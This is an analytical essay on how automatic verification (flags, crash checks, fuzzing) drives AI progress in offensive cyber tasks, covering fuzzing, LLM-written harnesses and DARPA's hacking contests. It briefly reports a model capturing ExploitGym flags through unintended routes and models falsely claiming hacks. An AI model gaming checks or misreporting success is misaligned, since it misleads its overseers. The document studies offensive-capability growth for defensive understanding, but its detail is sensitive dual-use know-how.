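# Automatic checking of hacking tasks and the speed of AI cyber capability gains

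## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Cyberoffense means getting into computer systems, and making them do things, against the wishes of the people who run them. AI systems now do parts of this work well, and one explanation for their progress is that a program can check the results of many hacking tasks. If an AI agent has to read a secret string from a locked server, for example, a program can confirm within a second whether the string it submits is correct. It is harder to check a decision such as waiting three weeks inside a company's network before touching the payroll database. Experienced intruders could disagree about whether that was wise, even after the operation had succeeded or failed.

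A check, or verifier, is a procedure that decides whether an attempt succeeded. A task is checkable when someone can confirm success cheaply, quickly and with few errors. It is fuzzy when judging the result takes expertise, a long wait or a lot of money. Several researchers expect AI to improve much faster at checkable tasks than at fuzzy ones. If they are right and enough of hacking is checkable, AI could become dangerously capable at cyberoffense while it is still mediocre at fuzzy tasks.

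### Vulnerabilities, exploits and flags

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that could let someone break a security rule. For example, a program might set aside memory for 100 characters but accept longer input. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about when someone finds or uses it.

An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to get a forbidden result, such as running the attacker's commands on someone else's machine. A proof of concept is an input that only shows the vulnerability is real, often by making the program crash. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that a proof of concept establishes only that an attacker can reach the vulnerability. Using it to do harm may take much more work.

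Flags come from hacking contests called capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs), in which the organisers hide a string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system where only a working attack should be able to reach it. The grader can then check the string and ignore the method. In *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, Eugene Yan divides the possible outcomes of an attack into successive stages: finding the flaw, triggering it, using it to run unauthorised code, and reaching a goal such as stealing data. Success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next, so each needs its own check.

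A real intrusion is longer than most exercises. The intruder looks for a way in, such as a software flaw, a stolen password or an employee who believes a false email. This provides a foothold, the first working access inside the network. The intruder then moves between machines, collecting passwords and permissions and trying to avoid detection by staff and monitoring software, until they reach their goal, perhaps theft or extortion. Yan's example is the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax, in which the attackers chained together a web server flaw, passwords stored in plain text and dozens of databases.

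An intruder finds out at once whether a stolen password works, but can't tell from an hour of silence whether the defenders have noticed the intrusion, because they may be watching without responding.

### Practising against a check, and searching with one

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model by having it attempt a task many times while a program marks each attempt. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make what it did in the passing attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out a worked solution. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), described RLVR as the major new stage that developers added to training in 2025. Practice on mathematics and code puzzles led models to break problems into steps on their own.

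Karpathy had set out the conditions for this kind of practice a month earlier, in remarks also quoted by Willison (2025). A trainer must be able to start a fresh attempt, run many attempts efficiently, and reward each one automatically. Software targets suit this well because a trainer can restore a damaged virtual machine to its starting state and let the model try again.

A check is also useful after training, when the model no longer changes. Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* separates the two uses. In search, the check steers repeated attempts at a single problem, and only the solution to that problem matters. In RLVR, the trainers apply the check to practice problems and want a model that does well on new ones. An attacker who needs only one way into one product can rely on search alone.

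The security researcher Sean Heelan, in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), tried search on a real zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. He built agents on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, two leading models of the time, and they produced more than 40 working exploits across six scenarios with different defences and goals. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four, mostly in under an hour each. A full-length Opus run cost about $30.

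The check in some of these scenarios was very simple. QuickJS cannot normally open a network connection, so Heelan's test program waited for one. If a connection arrived, the exploit had worked. Heelan cautions that the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times as complex as QuickJS.

An example with invented numbers shows why a check helps so much here. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent (real attempts by one model are less varied than that). The chance of at least one success in 300 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, and the check identifies which attempt worked. On a live network, suppose each failure also carries a 5% chance that the defenders notice and throw the intruder out. The chance of succeeding before that happens is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%, even with unlimited tries.

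Heelan himself notes that an agent can work on an exploit offline, on its own copy of the software, and use it only once it is finished. But getting in, moving between machines, keeping access and taking data out all require some searching inside the victim's network, where one wrong action can end the operation. He says his experiments provide less information about those tasks. As an indirect sign, he suggests watching whether AI agents take over from the engineers who keep companies' live systems running. One bad command in that job can likewise destroy a production database, so if AI agents can do it, attackers' agents can probably handle those tasks too.

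### What makes a check good enough

A check is useful for training when it is cheap to run, fast, accurate and hard to cheat. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives a similar list: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely matches the solution's real quality, and solutions are easy to rank by quality.

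Checking hacking attempts is cheap and fast once somebody has built the exercise, but building it can be slow. Yan reports that each of the 40 web-application flaws in CVE-Bench, a test of AI hacking skill, took between 5 and 24 hours of human work to reproduce and package. Automation reduces this work. David Brumley (2026), in *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, reports supplying some companies with up to 10,000 training environments a month. Brumley is a Carnegie Mellon professor and an executive at the security firm Bugcrowd, so he has an interest in the demand for such environments, but the figure gives an idea of the scale.

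The reason to have a program mark hacking tasks is accuracy. Brumley finds that models readily claim to have hacked something when they have not, and having another model read the claim is a poor substitute for running the attack and checking whether it works.

Cheating is harder to rule out. Training pushes a model towards whatever passes the check, which can lead to reward hacking, where the model passes without doing what the check was meant to test. A mild version shows up in ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn a known flaw into a working exploit that retrieves a flag. According to Cheng and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 of them through the intended flaw. The other 69 would still be useful to an attacker, but rewarding them in training would reinforce something other than the intended skill.

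Hacking tasks often lack one item on Wei's list, a way to rank attempts, because an agent either has the flag or does not. If a model fails every attempt at a hard target, the trainer has nothing to reinforce. ExploitBench, a test that Brumley helped build, addresses this problem by splitting the route from a bug to full control of a program into 16 capabilities and checking each one automatically.

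### From checkable to fuzzy

Most tasks fall between these extremes. In Wei's examples, a sudoku is slow to solve but trivial to check, a sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and a new diet can be proposed in a sentence but would take years to test. Hacking tasks vary in much the same way. Capturing a flag is much like solving a sudoku, because the result is easy to check. A written bug report with no demonstration is harder to check, because somebody has to read the code and decide whether the report is right. Choosing which company to attack, or how long to lie low, is much like proposing a diet, because the choice is slow to test.

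Preparation can make a task easier to check. Wei notes that a mathematics problem becomes trivial to check once the marker has an answer key. Similarly, hiding a flag in the target system makes a break-in trivial to check.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) distinguishes between tasks an AI can check for itself as it works, tasks its developers can check during training but the AI cannot check on the job, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. This distinction matters a good deal for hacking. The essay estimates that most of the drop in performance comes as soon as the AI can no longer check its own work. That estimate concerns ordinary software engineering and rests largely on one researcher's experience, so it may not carry over exactly to hacking.

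Trainers can check how well an agent avoids notice by installing detection software on a practice network and counting the alerts the agent sets off. On a real network, the agent usually cannot see the alerts, so it mostly cannot check whether it has been noticed. If Redwood Research is right about where performance drops, a good stealth score in training would help an intruder less than one might expect.

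### The argument and its critics

The case for expecting fast progress in cyberoffense runs as follows:

1. Many offensive tasks have good checks.
2. Training and search against good checks raise skill fast.
3. The skills raised in this way are enough for much real harm.
4. So the limits of AI on fuzzy tasks will not hold cyberoffense back.

The general form of the idea is Wei's "verifier's law", which states that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He expects AI to become much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others. His main evidence is that most well-known AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is limited because those benchmarks include few hard-to-verify tasks to compare with. As Wei notes, a benchmark that is hard to score would struggle to become popular.

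In an essay, Redwood Research made a more direct comparison using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Redwood estimated that in early 2026 the horizon was roughly 20 times longer on software tasks that were easy to check and needed few new ideas than on the standard task suite of the evaluator METR.

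Thomas Ptacek, who worked for 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, applied the idea to hacking in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026): "You can't design a better problem for an LLM agent than exploitation research." He thinks so partly because an exploit either works or fails, and a program can test which. Heelan goes further and recommends planning for a near future in which a group's hacking is limited by how much model output it can buy, and much less by how many hackers it employs.

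The claim that hacking has good checks is weaker for real programs, which usually contain more than one bug. Brumley explains that if a check accepts any crash, a model can collect rewards for the same easy flaw repeatedly, but if the check accepts only the expected flaw, it may reject a real discovery.

Critics of the link between checks and fast progress say the skill may have come from somewhere else. Ptacek also credits the models' vast knowledge of source code and of documented types of bug. A LessWrong commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* thought that AI does well on such tasks partly because they are easy to split up and delegate. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026), Anthropic did not train that model on security tasks, and its hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work.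 (OpenAI did train its GPT-5.3-Codex to identify vulnerabilities, SecurityBrief Asia reports.) The Mythos case is evidence against the idea that models have to train on flags and exploits, but it weakens the broader claim about checks less, because coding is one of the most checkable things a model can practise.

The step from skill to real harm is probably the easiest to challenge. The UK's AI Security Institute observes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) that even expert-level capture-the-flag exercises test skills in isolation, whereas real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines. The institute's simulated networks at that time had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts.

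There is also disagreement about how far fuzzy tasks will lag, if they lag at all. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was very confident about verifiable tasks and had a little doubt about ones like writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. But he also said that skills learned on verifiable tasks were already carrying over to the rest. Patel was less sure, and wondered why verification should need so much emphasis if the models generalise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, mostly agreed with Amodei but added that models do less well outside the kinds of task they trained on. For cyberoffense, strong carry-over would make the contrast between checkable and fuzzy tasks less important, but it would not reassure defenders, since an intruder's planning and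 patience would improve along with the exploits.

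## Fuzzing, which finds bugs by watching for crashes

Programmers were using automatic checks to search for vulnerabilities long before language models could help. In fuzzing, a tool runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. A traditional fuzzer doesn't understand the program, and nearly all of its inputs are useless. It still finds real bugs, because it can often try more than a thousand inputs a second and a crash is easy to recognise. The record of fuzzing gives a good idea of how much a quick automatic check can achieve when the attempts involve little intelligence.

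### The fuzzing loop

The most popular fuzzers use coverage, a record of which code the inputs have reached so far, to guide the search. A person usually supplies a few ordinary inputs to begin with, such as small images for a program that displays images. The fuzzer then repeats a loop:

1. Pick a saved input and mutate it, for example by flipping a few bits or deleting a chunk.
2. Run the program on the mutated input.
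3. Record which code the program reached.
4. If the input reached new code, save it for further mutation.
5. If the program crashed, save the input separately so that a programmer can reproduce the crash.

Saving inputs that reach new code can greatly reduce the number of tries a fuzzer needs. Suppose a program processes a file only if its first four bytes have particular values. A fuzzer that had to guess all four at once would need about four billion tries on average (256⁴). But if the program compares the bytes one at a time, each correct byte leads to new code, so the fuzzer can save that input and build on it. It then needs about 256 tries per byte, or roughly a thousand in total, provided that it mutates the right byte each time. Coverage works like the partial credit that ExploitBench gives to models, because it shows which failed attempts made progress.

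Much software can't take a fuzzer's input directly. A library, for instance, is a collection of functions that run only when another program calls them. Someone has to write a harness, a short program that passes each generated input to the function under test. The fuzzer tests only the code that a harness reaches.

### What a crash proves

Many memory errors do not crash a program. An input that is one character too long for its space may overwrite a neighbouring value while the program carries on. Programmers therefore fuzz a version of the program with a sanitizer built in. Sanitizers "inject assertions into the program" (Böhme and Cadar, 2020, *Fuzzing*), which are small tests that run along with the original code. The best-known sanitizer, AddressSanitizer, tests whether the program is using memory it is allowed to use. If not, it stops the program and reports the error.

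This is an excellent check for memory errors. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, 112 bugs that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and every one was real. But a real bug may not be useful to an attacker. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) counts 22 vulnerabilities among the same 112 reports, and Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 high-severity.

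Sometimes the bug is in the harness. In one case from Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024), AddressSanitizer correctly reported that a compression library had read freed memory, but the harness had freed it too early. Such mistakes are fairly common. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* describes an audit of 586 harnesses in everyday use that led to 53 proposed fixes.

Watching for crashes does not help find faulty logic or missing permission checks. Suppose a bank's website lets any customer read another customer's statements by changing a number in the page address. The program doesn't crash or break any rule about memory, so a fuzzer can't distinguish the stolen statement from any other successful page. An automatic check would need rules for who is allowed to see what, and somebody would have to write them. Testers can sometimes avoid writing such rules by running two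 programs that follow the same standard and comparing their output, but most software has no equivalent program to compare against.

### OSS-Fuzz and the cost of the next bug

The largest public fuzzing effort is OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google launched in 2016 to fuzz open-source software continuously. By May 2025, according to Google, it had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs across 1,000 projects. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* gives a higher project count, more than 1,300. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, put the service's false alarm rate close to zero. Both work at Google, but they have little room to exaggerate because anyone can reproduce a crash.

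Fuzzing finds many bugs early. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), which covers a million OSS-Fuzz sessions, found that the first session detected a bug in about 36% of projects and the second in 20%. Fuzzing continued to find bugs at a lower rate even after thousands of sessions.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found that adding machines speeds up the discovery of the same bugs proportionally, but that finding each additional bug within a fixed time requires exponentially more machines. They studied almost 300 open-source programs using more than four years of processor time. With 512 machines instead of one, the time to trigger the same 166 crashes fell from almost six hours to under a minute.

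Both results follow from some bugs being much rarer than others. Let one machine run a million inputs a day on a program with a long list of hidden bugs. The easiest bug turns up once in a million inputs on average, the next once in two million, the next once in four million, and so on. The expected number of bugs after a day is then:

- about 1.5 with one machine
- about 2.4 with two machines
- about 3.3 with four machines
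- about 11 with 1,024 machines

After the first few machines, each doubling of the number of machines adds about one bug, so a thousandfold increase in computing power yields only ten more. Yet 1,024 machines would need only 84 seconds to find what one machine finds in a day.

If bug *i* turns up with probability pᵢ on each input, the expected number of distinct bugs found after n inputs is the sum of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all the bugs. Each term stays near zero until n approaches 1/pᵢ, and then rises quickly towards one. When each bug is half as common as the last, the fuzzer needs twice as many inputs to have about the same chance of finding the next one.

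Böhme and Falk give an example of what this could mean for an attacker. Suppose Google no longer finds bugs with 25,000 machines, so it switches to 2.5 million and finds and fixes five critical bugs in a month. An attacker using the same fuzzer for a month on 250 million machines would then find at most five more.

The exponential growth in the number of machines needed is a pattern in their data. It depends on how rare the remaining bugs are, and would not hold if all the bugs were equally rare. Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by speeding up recorded runs, assuming that machines could share discoveries instantly and without overhead. They expected real machines to do worse, but *UltraFuzz* (2020) reports that a well-organised group of fuzzers can speed up by a factor greater than the number of machines. That might make extra machines more useful, although the rare bugs would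 still be rare.

The more important objection is that the law assumes the fuzzer stays the same. Cornelius Aschermann, a practitioner whom Böhme and Falk quote, pointed out that better mutations and feedback can reduce the computation needed to find a particular bug by orders of magnitude. For example, a fuzzer given the grammar of a programming language can generate valid programs, while one that flips random bits mostly produces files that the target rejects at once.

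### Harnesses written by language models

Google first used language models to extend fuzzing to code it had not reached. In the process Google describes, a model drafts a harness, corrects it until it compiles, tries it out and fixes obvious mistakes. After a longer run, the model examines any crashes to decide whether the fault is in the project or the harness. The fuzzer still generates the inputs, and the crash check is unchanged.

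By November 2024 this had added more than 370,000 lines of coverage across 272 projects and led to the discovery of 26 previously unknown vulnerabilities. The projects had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. One of the vulnerabilities was in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Google thinks it had probably been there for two decades and that no existing human-written harness could have exposed it.

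A new harness can find bugs even in code that an old one already reaches. In cJSON, a small library, a model's harness found a new vulnerability in a function that already had a human-written harness. Coverage shows which lines have run, but a line may fail only under settings that the old harness never used.

More recently, FuzzingBrain generated 472 harnesses for 58 libraries connected to Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser, and reported 30 vulnerabilities after two weeks.

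### Finding what fuzzers missed

Language models can also look for bugs by reading the code and then testing possible flaws. In an early success, Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Google's Project Zero security team and Google DeepMind, found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine (Google Project Zero, 2024). SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed* reports that Google's researchers then tried to find the same flaw with traditional fuzzing and could not. In 2025 Big Sleep found another SQLite flaw. According to Google Cloud, only attackers had known about it, and they were about to use it. Techzine reports that years of fuzzing and manual inspection had missed this flaw too.

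The number of vulnerabilities found by AI grew quickly in 2026. In February, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software, including projects that had already undergone millions of hours of fuzzing. They focused on memory errors because these are easy to confirm. The security company AISLE says its AI system found all twelve zero-days announced with OpenSSL's January release (quoted in Schneier on Security, *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, 2026).

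Three of the examples from Opus 4.6 show what the model was doing differently:

- In GhostScript, which processes PDF files, the model tried fuzzing and then manual analysis without success. It went on to read the project's history, found an earlier security fix, and looked for a place where the developers had not applied it.
- In OpenSC, a tool for smart cards, the model searched for functions that programmers often misuse. It found a flaw in a line that fuzzers rarely reached, because an input had to meet many conditions to get there.
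- In CGIF, a library for GIF images, the model noticed that the code assumed compressed data would always be smaller than the original. It understood the compression method well enough to construct an exception. Even a fuzzer that had reached every line and branch could have missed this flaw.

A flaw in FFmpeg, a video library, shows even more clearly that running a line of code in tests doesn't guarantee finding its bugs. Anthropic reports that automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. The flaw appears only when a single video frame has more than 65,000 sections, and ordinary video has a handful. Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw, which had gone undetected for 16 years. Carlini and colleagues add that it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

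Most of these results come from companies describing their own AI systems, but Mozilla provides some outside support. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview had found 271 of them for a single release. Fuzzing and other older techniques found about 37. Some of the bugs had been in the code for 15 or 20 years.

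Fuzzers are still useful. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), from the Chrome security team, says that fuzzing remains especially good at finding bugs that arise when distant parts of the code interact, though AI found one such bug for Mozilla, so fuzzers may not keep this advantage. Kilian and Ingram also argue that constant scanning with the best models costs too much for most open-source projects. In Anthropic's tests, a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and turned up several dozen findings, while a fuzzer can try a thousand inputs in a second.

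### Better attempts against the same check

Crash checks had been available for this software for years, so they can't by themselves explain the jump in 2026. Anthropic tests its models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and grades the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 got past the second level only once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the lowest two levels and a handful at the next two, and it took full control of the program's execution in ten cases. The targets and grading were the same for both models, so the improvement must have come from better attempts.

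The check still mattered, because without it the better attempts would have been hard to use. Mozilla had tried older models, including GPT-4, as code reviewers, but they raised too many false alarms to be practical. It built its later system on its fuzzing infrastructure and let the model write and run a test case for each suspected bug, which filtered out false alarms. Mozilla credits both this change and better models for its results, but does not say how much each contributed. Ben Asher and colleagues likewise found that Claude works best when it can check its own work with a trusted tool, because it can then keep trying until it succeeds.

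*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) uses a simple mathematical model that gives each bug-finder a starting speed and a measure of how much harder each successive bug is to find. Simple fuzzers in the model run out of new bugs within months, while more creative searchers are still finding them ten years later, even if they work more slowly. This result depends on the values chosen for the model, but it fits the long-hidden bugs that language models have since found. It also suggests that the exponential growth in effort described by Böhme and Falk may be a poor guide to AI progress, because a new AI model can easily find bugs that the old one found very rarely. Repeated runs of the same AI model could still require steeply increasing effort to find new bugs.

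Language models can also find flaws that never cause a crash. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found many logic flaws, including one in a cryptography library that let an attacker bypass certificate authentication. AddressSanitizer's near-perfect confirmation isn't available for such flaws, so somebody has to judge whether the program's behaviour is really wrong. Human review also shows that the model's reports are less reliable than a sanitizer's. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 2026, reviewers had assessed 1,752 reported flaws of all kinds that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, and 62% deserved that rating.

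## Hacking contests between machines, from 2016 to 2025

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, has held two contests in which computers had to find and repair software flaws without human help. The Cyber Grand Challenge ended in 2016 and the AI Cyber Challenge in 2025. Automatic checks decided most of the scoring in both, but only the 2025 competitors had large language models. Comparing the contests therefore helps to separate the effect of automatic checking from that of the models.

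### The Cyber Grand Challenge

More than 100 teams registered for the Cyber Grand Challenge. In a qualifying event their systems had 24 hours to analyse 131 programs, and the best seven went on to a final in Las Vegas.

In the final, each system defended a server that ran the same programs as its opponents' servers. DARPA's *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*, a brochure for the audience, describes the programs as small and original, each with one or more vulnerabilities. The systems received only the compiled machine code. Over 96 rounds, they had to find the flaws, attack the other servers and repair their own copies.

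Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) explain in *House Rules* that they designed the scoring so that a program could measure every part of it, because there would be too many submissions to judge by hand. The measurements also had to come out the same when the organisers replayed a round, which took a lot of engineering.

The programs ran on DECREE, a simplified operating system based on Linux. Programs normally use system calls to get services from the operating system, such as opening a file. Linux has hundreds of these calls, but DECREE had only seven, according to Trail of Bits' *Your tool works better than mine?* (2016). The organisers also took all random numbers from a generator with a known starting value. Timings still varied between runs until the organisers moved the contest's supporting machines to a different operating system.

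A system could prove a vulnerability in either of two ways:

- It could crash the program with agreed values in two of the processor's registers, which are small storage slots. One of these registers determines which instruction runs next, so this stood in for taking over the program.
- It could read four consecutive bytes from a special area of memory whose contents changed each time the program started. This stood in for stealing a secret.

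Both proofs were stricter than a fuzzer's crash check, but they weren't perfect. One team sometimes guessed the secret bytes at random and was right once.

For each program in each round, the referee multiplied three numbers:

- availability, from 0 to 1, which fell if a repaired program failed its tests or used too much time or memory
- security, which was 2 if no opponent proved a vulnerability in the system's copy and 1 otherwise
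- evaluation, which rose from 1 to 2 with the share of opponents that the system successfully attacked

If a system kept its program working perfectly, no opponent attacked it successfully, and its own attack succeeded against three of the six opponents, it scored 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3 out of a possible 4.

Installing a repair took the program offline for a round, so the system scored zero for it in that round. This made repairs a poor investment unless somebody was attacking, and the competitors proved vulnerabilities in only 20 of the 82 programs. The blogger fuzzyll (2016), in *The Only Winning Move*, used DARPA's raw data to work out how a system that did nothing at all would have scored:

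| System | Team | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 |
| Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 |
| Doing nothing | (hypothetical) | 258,500 |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 |
| Rubeus | Deep Red | 251,759 |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 |
| Jima | CSDS | 246,437 |
| Crspy | disekt | 236,248 |

The hypothetical score for an idle machine may be a little too high, since some attacks failed because every opponent had already repaired the flaw, and they might have worked on an idle system. Even so, five of the seven finalists apparently did worse than an idle machine would have. Mayhem, the winner, did nothing for about the last 30 rounds because data was reaching it too slowly.

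### Mayhem and symbolic execution

Mayhem grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University by David Brumley and his colleagues, who founded ForAllSecure to develop it. It combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, which calculates inputs instead of guessing them.

A symbolic executor treats the input as an unknown, x, and follows the program's code. At each branch, it records the condition x must meet for the program to take each path. It then solves the conditions along a chosen path to find an input that follows it. Suppose a program reaches a faulty line only if 3x + 11 = 3,000,002. A fuzzer would have to guess the one right number, and coverage would not help if every wrong number led to the same code. A symbolic executor solves the equation and tries 999,997.

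A program with 30 independent yes-or-no branches has 2³⁰ possible routes, or about a billion, and real programs have far more branches. In *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, the original paper on Mayhem, Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues name managing these routes without running out of memory as one of their two main technical challenges.

Brumley (2018) reports in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs in the contest and symbolic execution 33%. But the two methods depended on each other. The symbolic executor would often reach a promising part of the program and hand it to the fuzzer, which then found the bug.

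Mayhem could also find bugs in ordinary software and cheaply exploit some of the easy ones. Brumley describes a scan of 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux, that found 13,875 new bugs. For about 250 of them, fewer than 2%, Mayhem produced an exploit that would give an attacker a command line, at a cost of $21 per exploit.

### Mayhem against human teams

The organisers of the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, invited Mayhem to play against people straight after its victory. They also ran that year's human final on DECREE, so Mayhem was playing on a system designed for machines.

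Mayhem finished last of 15 teams. It scored 72,047, the team just above it 73,368, and the winners 113,555, according to Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016), which ran the contest. Mike Walker, who managed the Cyber Grand Challenge, had said that any finish except last place would be shocking (DARPA, 2016). Still, Mayhem was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days.

Brumley also mentored the winning human team, so he could compare the two closely. At one point the human players suspected a line of code but couldn't work out how to exploit it. Mayhem managed it in a fraction of a second, because the exploit depended on keeping track of a very complicated program state. But Mayhem could look only for the types of flaw its engineers had programmed it to find, while people could invent new types of attack and had better intuition about where to look.

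The contest left out much of what makes real hacking difficult. The programs were small, and each was known to contain a flaw. Failed attacks carried no penalty. A system could make up to ten attempts per round against each opponent's copy of a program, and a few teams sent useless attacks when they had nothing better. A system risked revealing a working attack to opponents, who could study the traffic, but it did not have to explore a wider network or avoid being removed from it.

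### The AI Cyber Challenge

In 2023 DARPA launched the AI Cyber Challenge, which shifted the emphasis from attack to repair and moved the contest to real open-source software written in C and Java. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the contest, and the organisers encouraged teams to use language models. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in 2025.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *SoK*. They had access to the contest's database and the finalists' code, though some of them belong to the winning team and others to a company that helped run the contest. The scored part of the final used 24 real projects, including the network tool Wireshark, which has 4.9 million lines of code. The organisers had inserted 63 flaws. They wrote most of these by hand, drawing on past vulnerabilities, so that the language models could not simply remember them from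 training. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, and each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as a flaw that lets an input crash the program through one of the supplied harnesses. A system submitted the input as proof, and the referee tried to reproduce the crash. Systems didn't have to show control of the program or steal a secret, so this was a weaker test of attacking skill than the one in 2016.

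The crash check covered more than memory errors. Some of the planted flaws let an attacker run forbidden commands or reach files outside the program's intended folder. A sanitizer with a rule against such behaviour can stop the program, turning a logic flaw into a crash that can be detected automatically.

A patch had to compile, pass the available tests of the program's normal functions, and stop every crashing input that any team or the organisers had produced for the same flaw. The last requirement made it harder for a patch to pass by blocking one particular input without fixing the flaw.

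A patch was worth up to six points and a crashing input up to two, and both lost value over time. Teams could earn more by assessing bug reports and by correctly matching their findings to their patches. DARPA penalized wrong submissions by multiplying a team's score on each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r was the share of its submissions that were accurate, so a team that was wrong half the time lost about 6%. These penalties moved Theori, a South Korean and American team, from second place to third.

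### What the systems found and repaired

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems in the final together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. Part of the improvement may come from changes to the contest, since the final used a different set of flaws and placed fewer restrictions on the systems' computing.

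The systems also found real flaws that the organisers had not planted. DARPA counts 18 of these and 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues count 25 and 12. Most of the real Java flaws on their list made a program run out of memory or stack space. An attacker might use such a flaw to knock a service offline, but not to get into a network. The check rewarded these crashes the same way as more dangerous ones.

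DARPA gives a low average cost of about $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a successful task could be a crashing input, a patch, a verdict on a bug report or a bundle linking them. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws found. The cost per flaw is inflated because seven teams searched for the same flaws separately.

Patches were harder to judge than crashes. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, the planted flaws and inputs that triggered them. Its patches passed the automatic checks for 53 flaws, but human reviewers rejected the patches for 20 of those. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, for example by limiting how often a faulty loop could repeat. The contest systems also made such mistakes, though mostly less often.

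Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won with 392.8 points. The security company Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. Much of Team Atlanta's lead came from staying online. The systems built by Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive at first, but stopped working after the third and fourth of the seven phases. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only basic techniques would have reached the top three if it had run reliably. Breakdowns also distorted the 2016 results, so the scores from both contests reflect reliability as well as hacking skill.

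### Nine years with a good check

Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same 63 flaws, with 16 processor cores for each harness, to see what the competing systems added. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The competing systems found 22 flaws that it missed, including 14 in Java. The fuzzer and the systems had to crash the same programs through the same harnesses, so the check can't explain the difference in what they found.

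Most teams beat the ordinary fuzzer on some flaws. Zhang and colleagues give language models most of the credit, because few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways. One team, all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain, added only language models to parallel fuzzing and found several flaws that the ordinary fuzzer missed.

The models did work that had previously needed a person who understood the code. They picked out suspicious functions, worked out what kind of file a program expected, and wrote short Python scripts to generate it. One planted flaw could be triggered only by a valid PDF containing a particular type of form, which a model can construct after reading the code. The models also wrote the patches. Only Team Atlanta still used a form of symbolic execution, which had been central to Mayhem.

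In 15 of the 22 cases, the task pointed the system to a recent change in the code, which narrowed the search considerably. Every system missed two flaws in the networking tool curl that required encryption or similar calculations, because the models kept making mistakes in those calculations.

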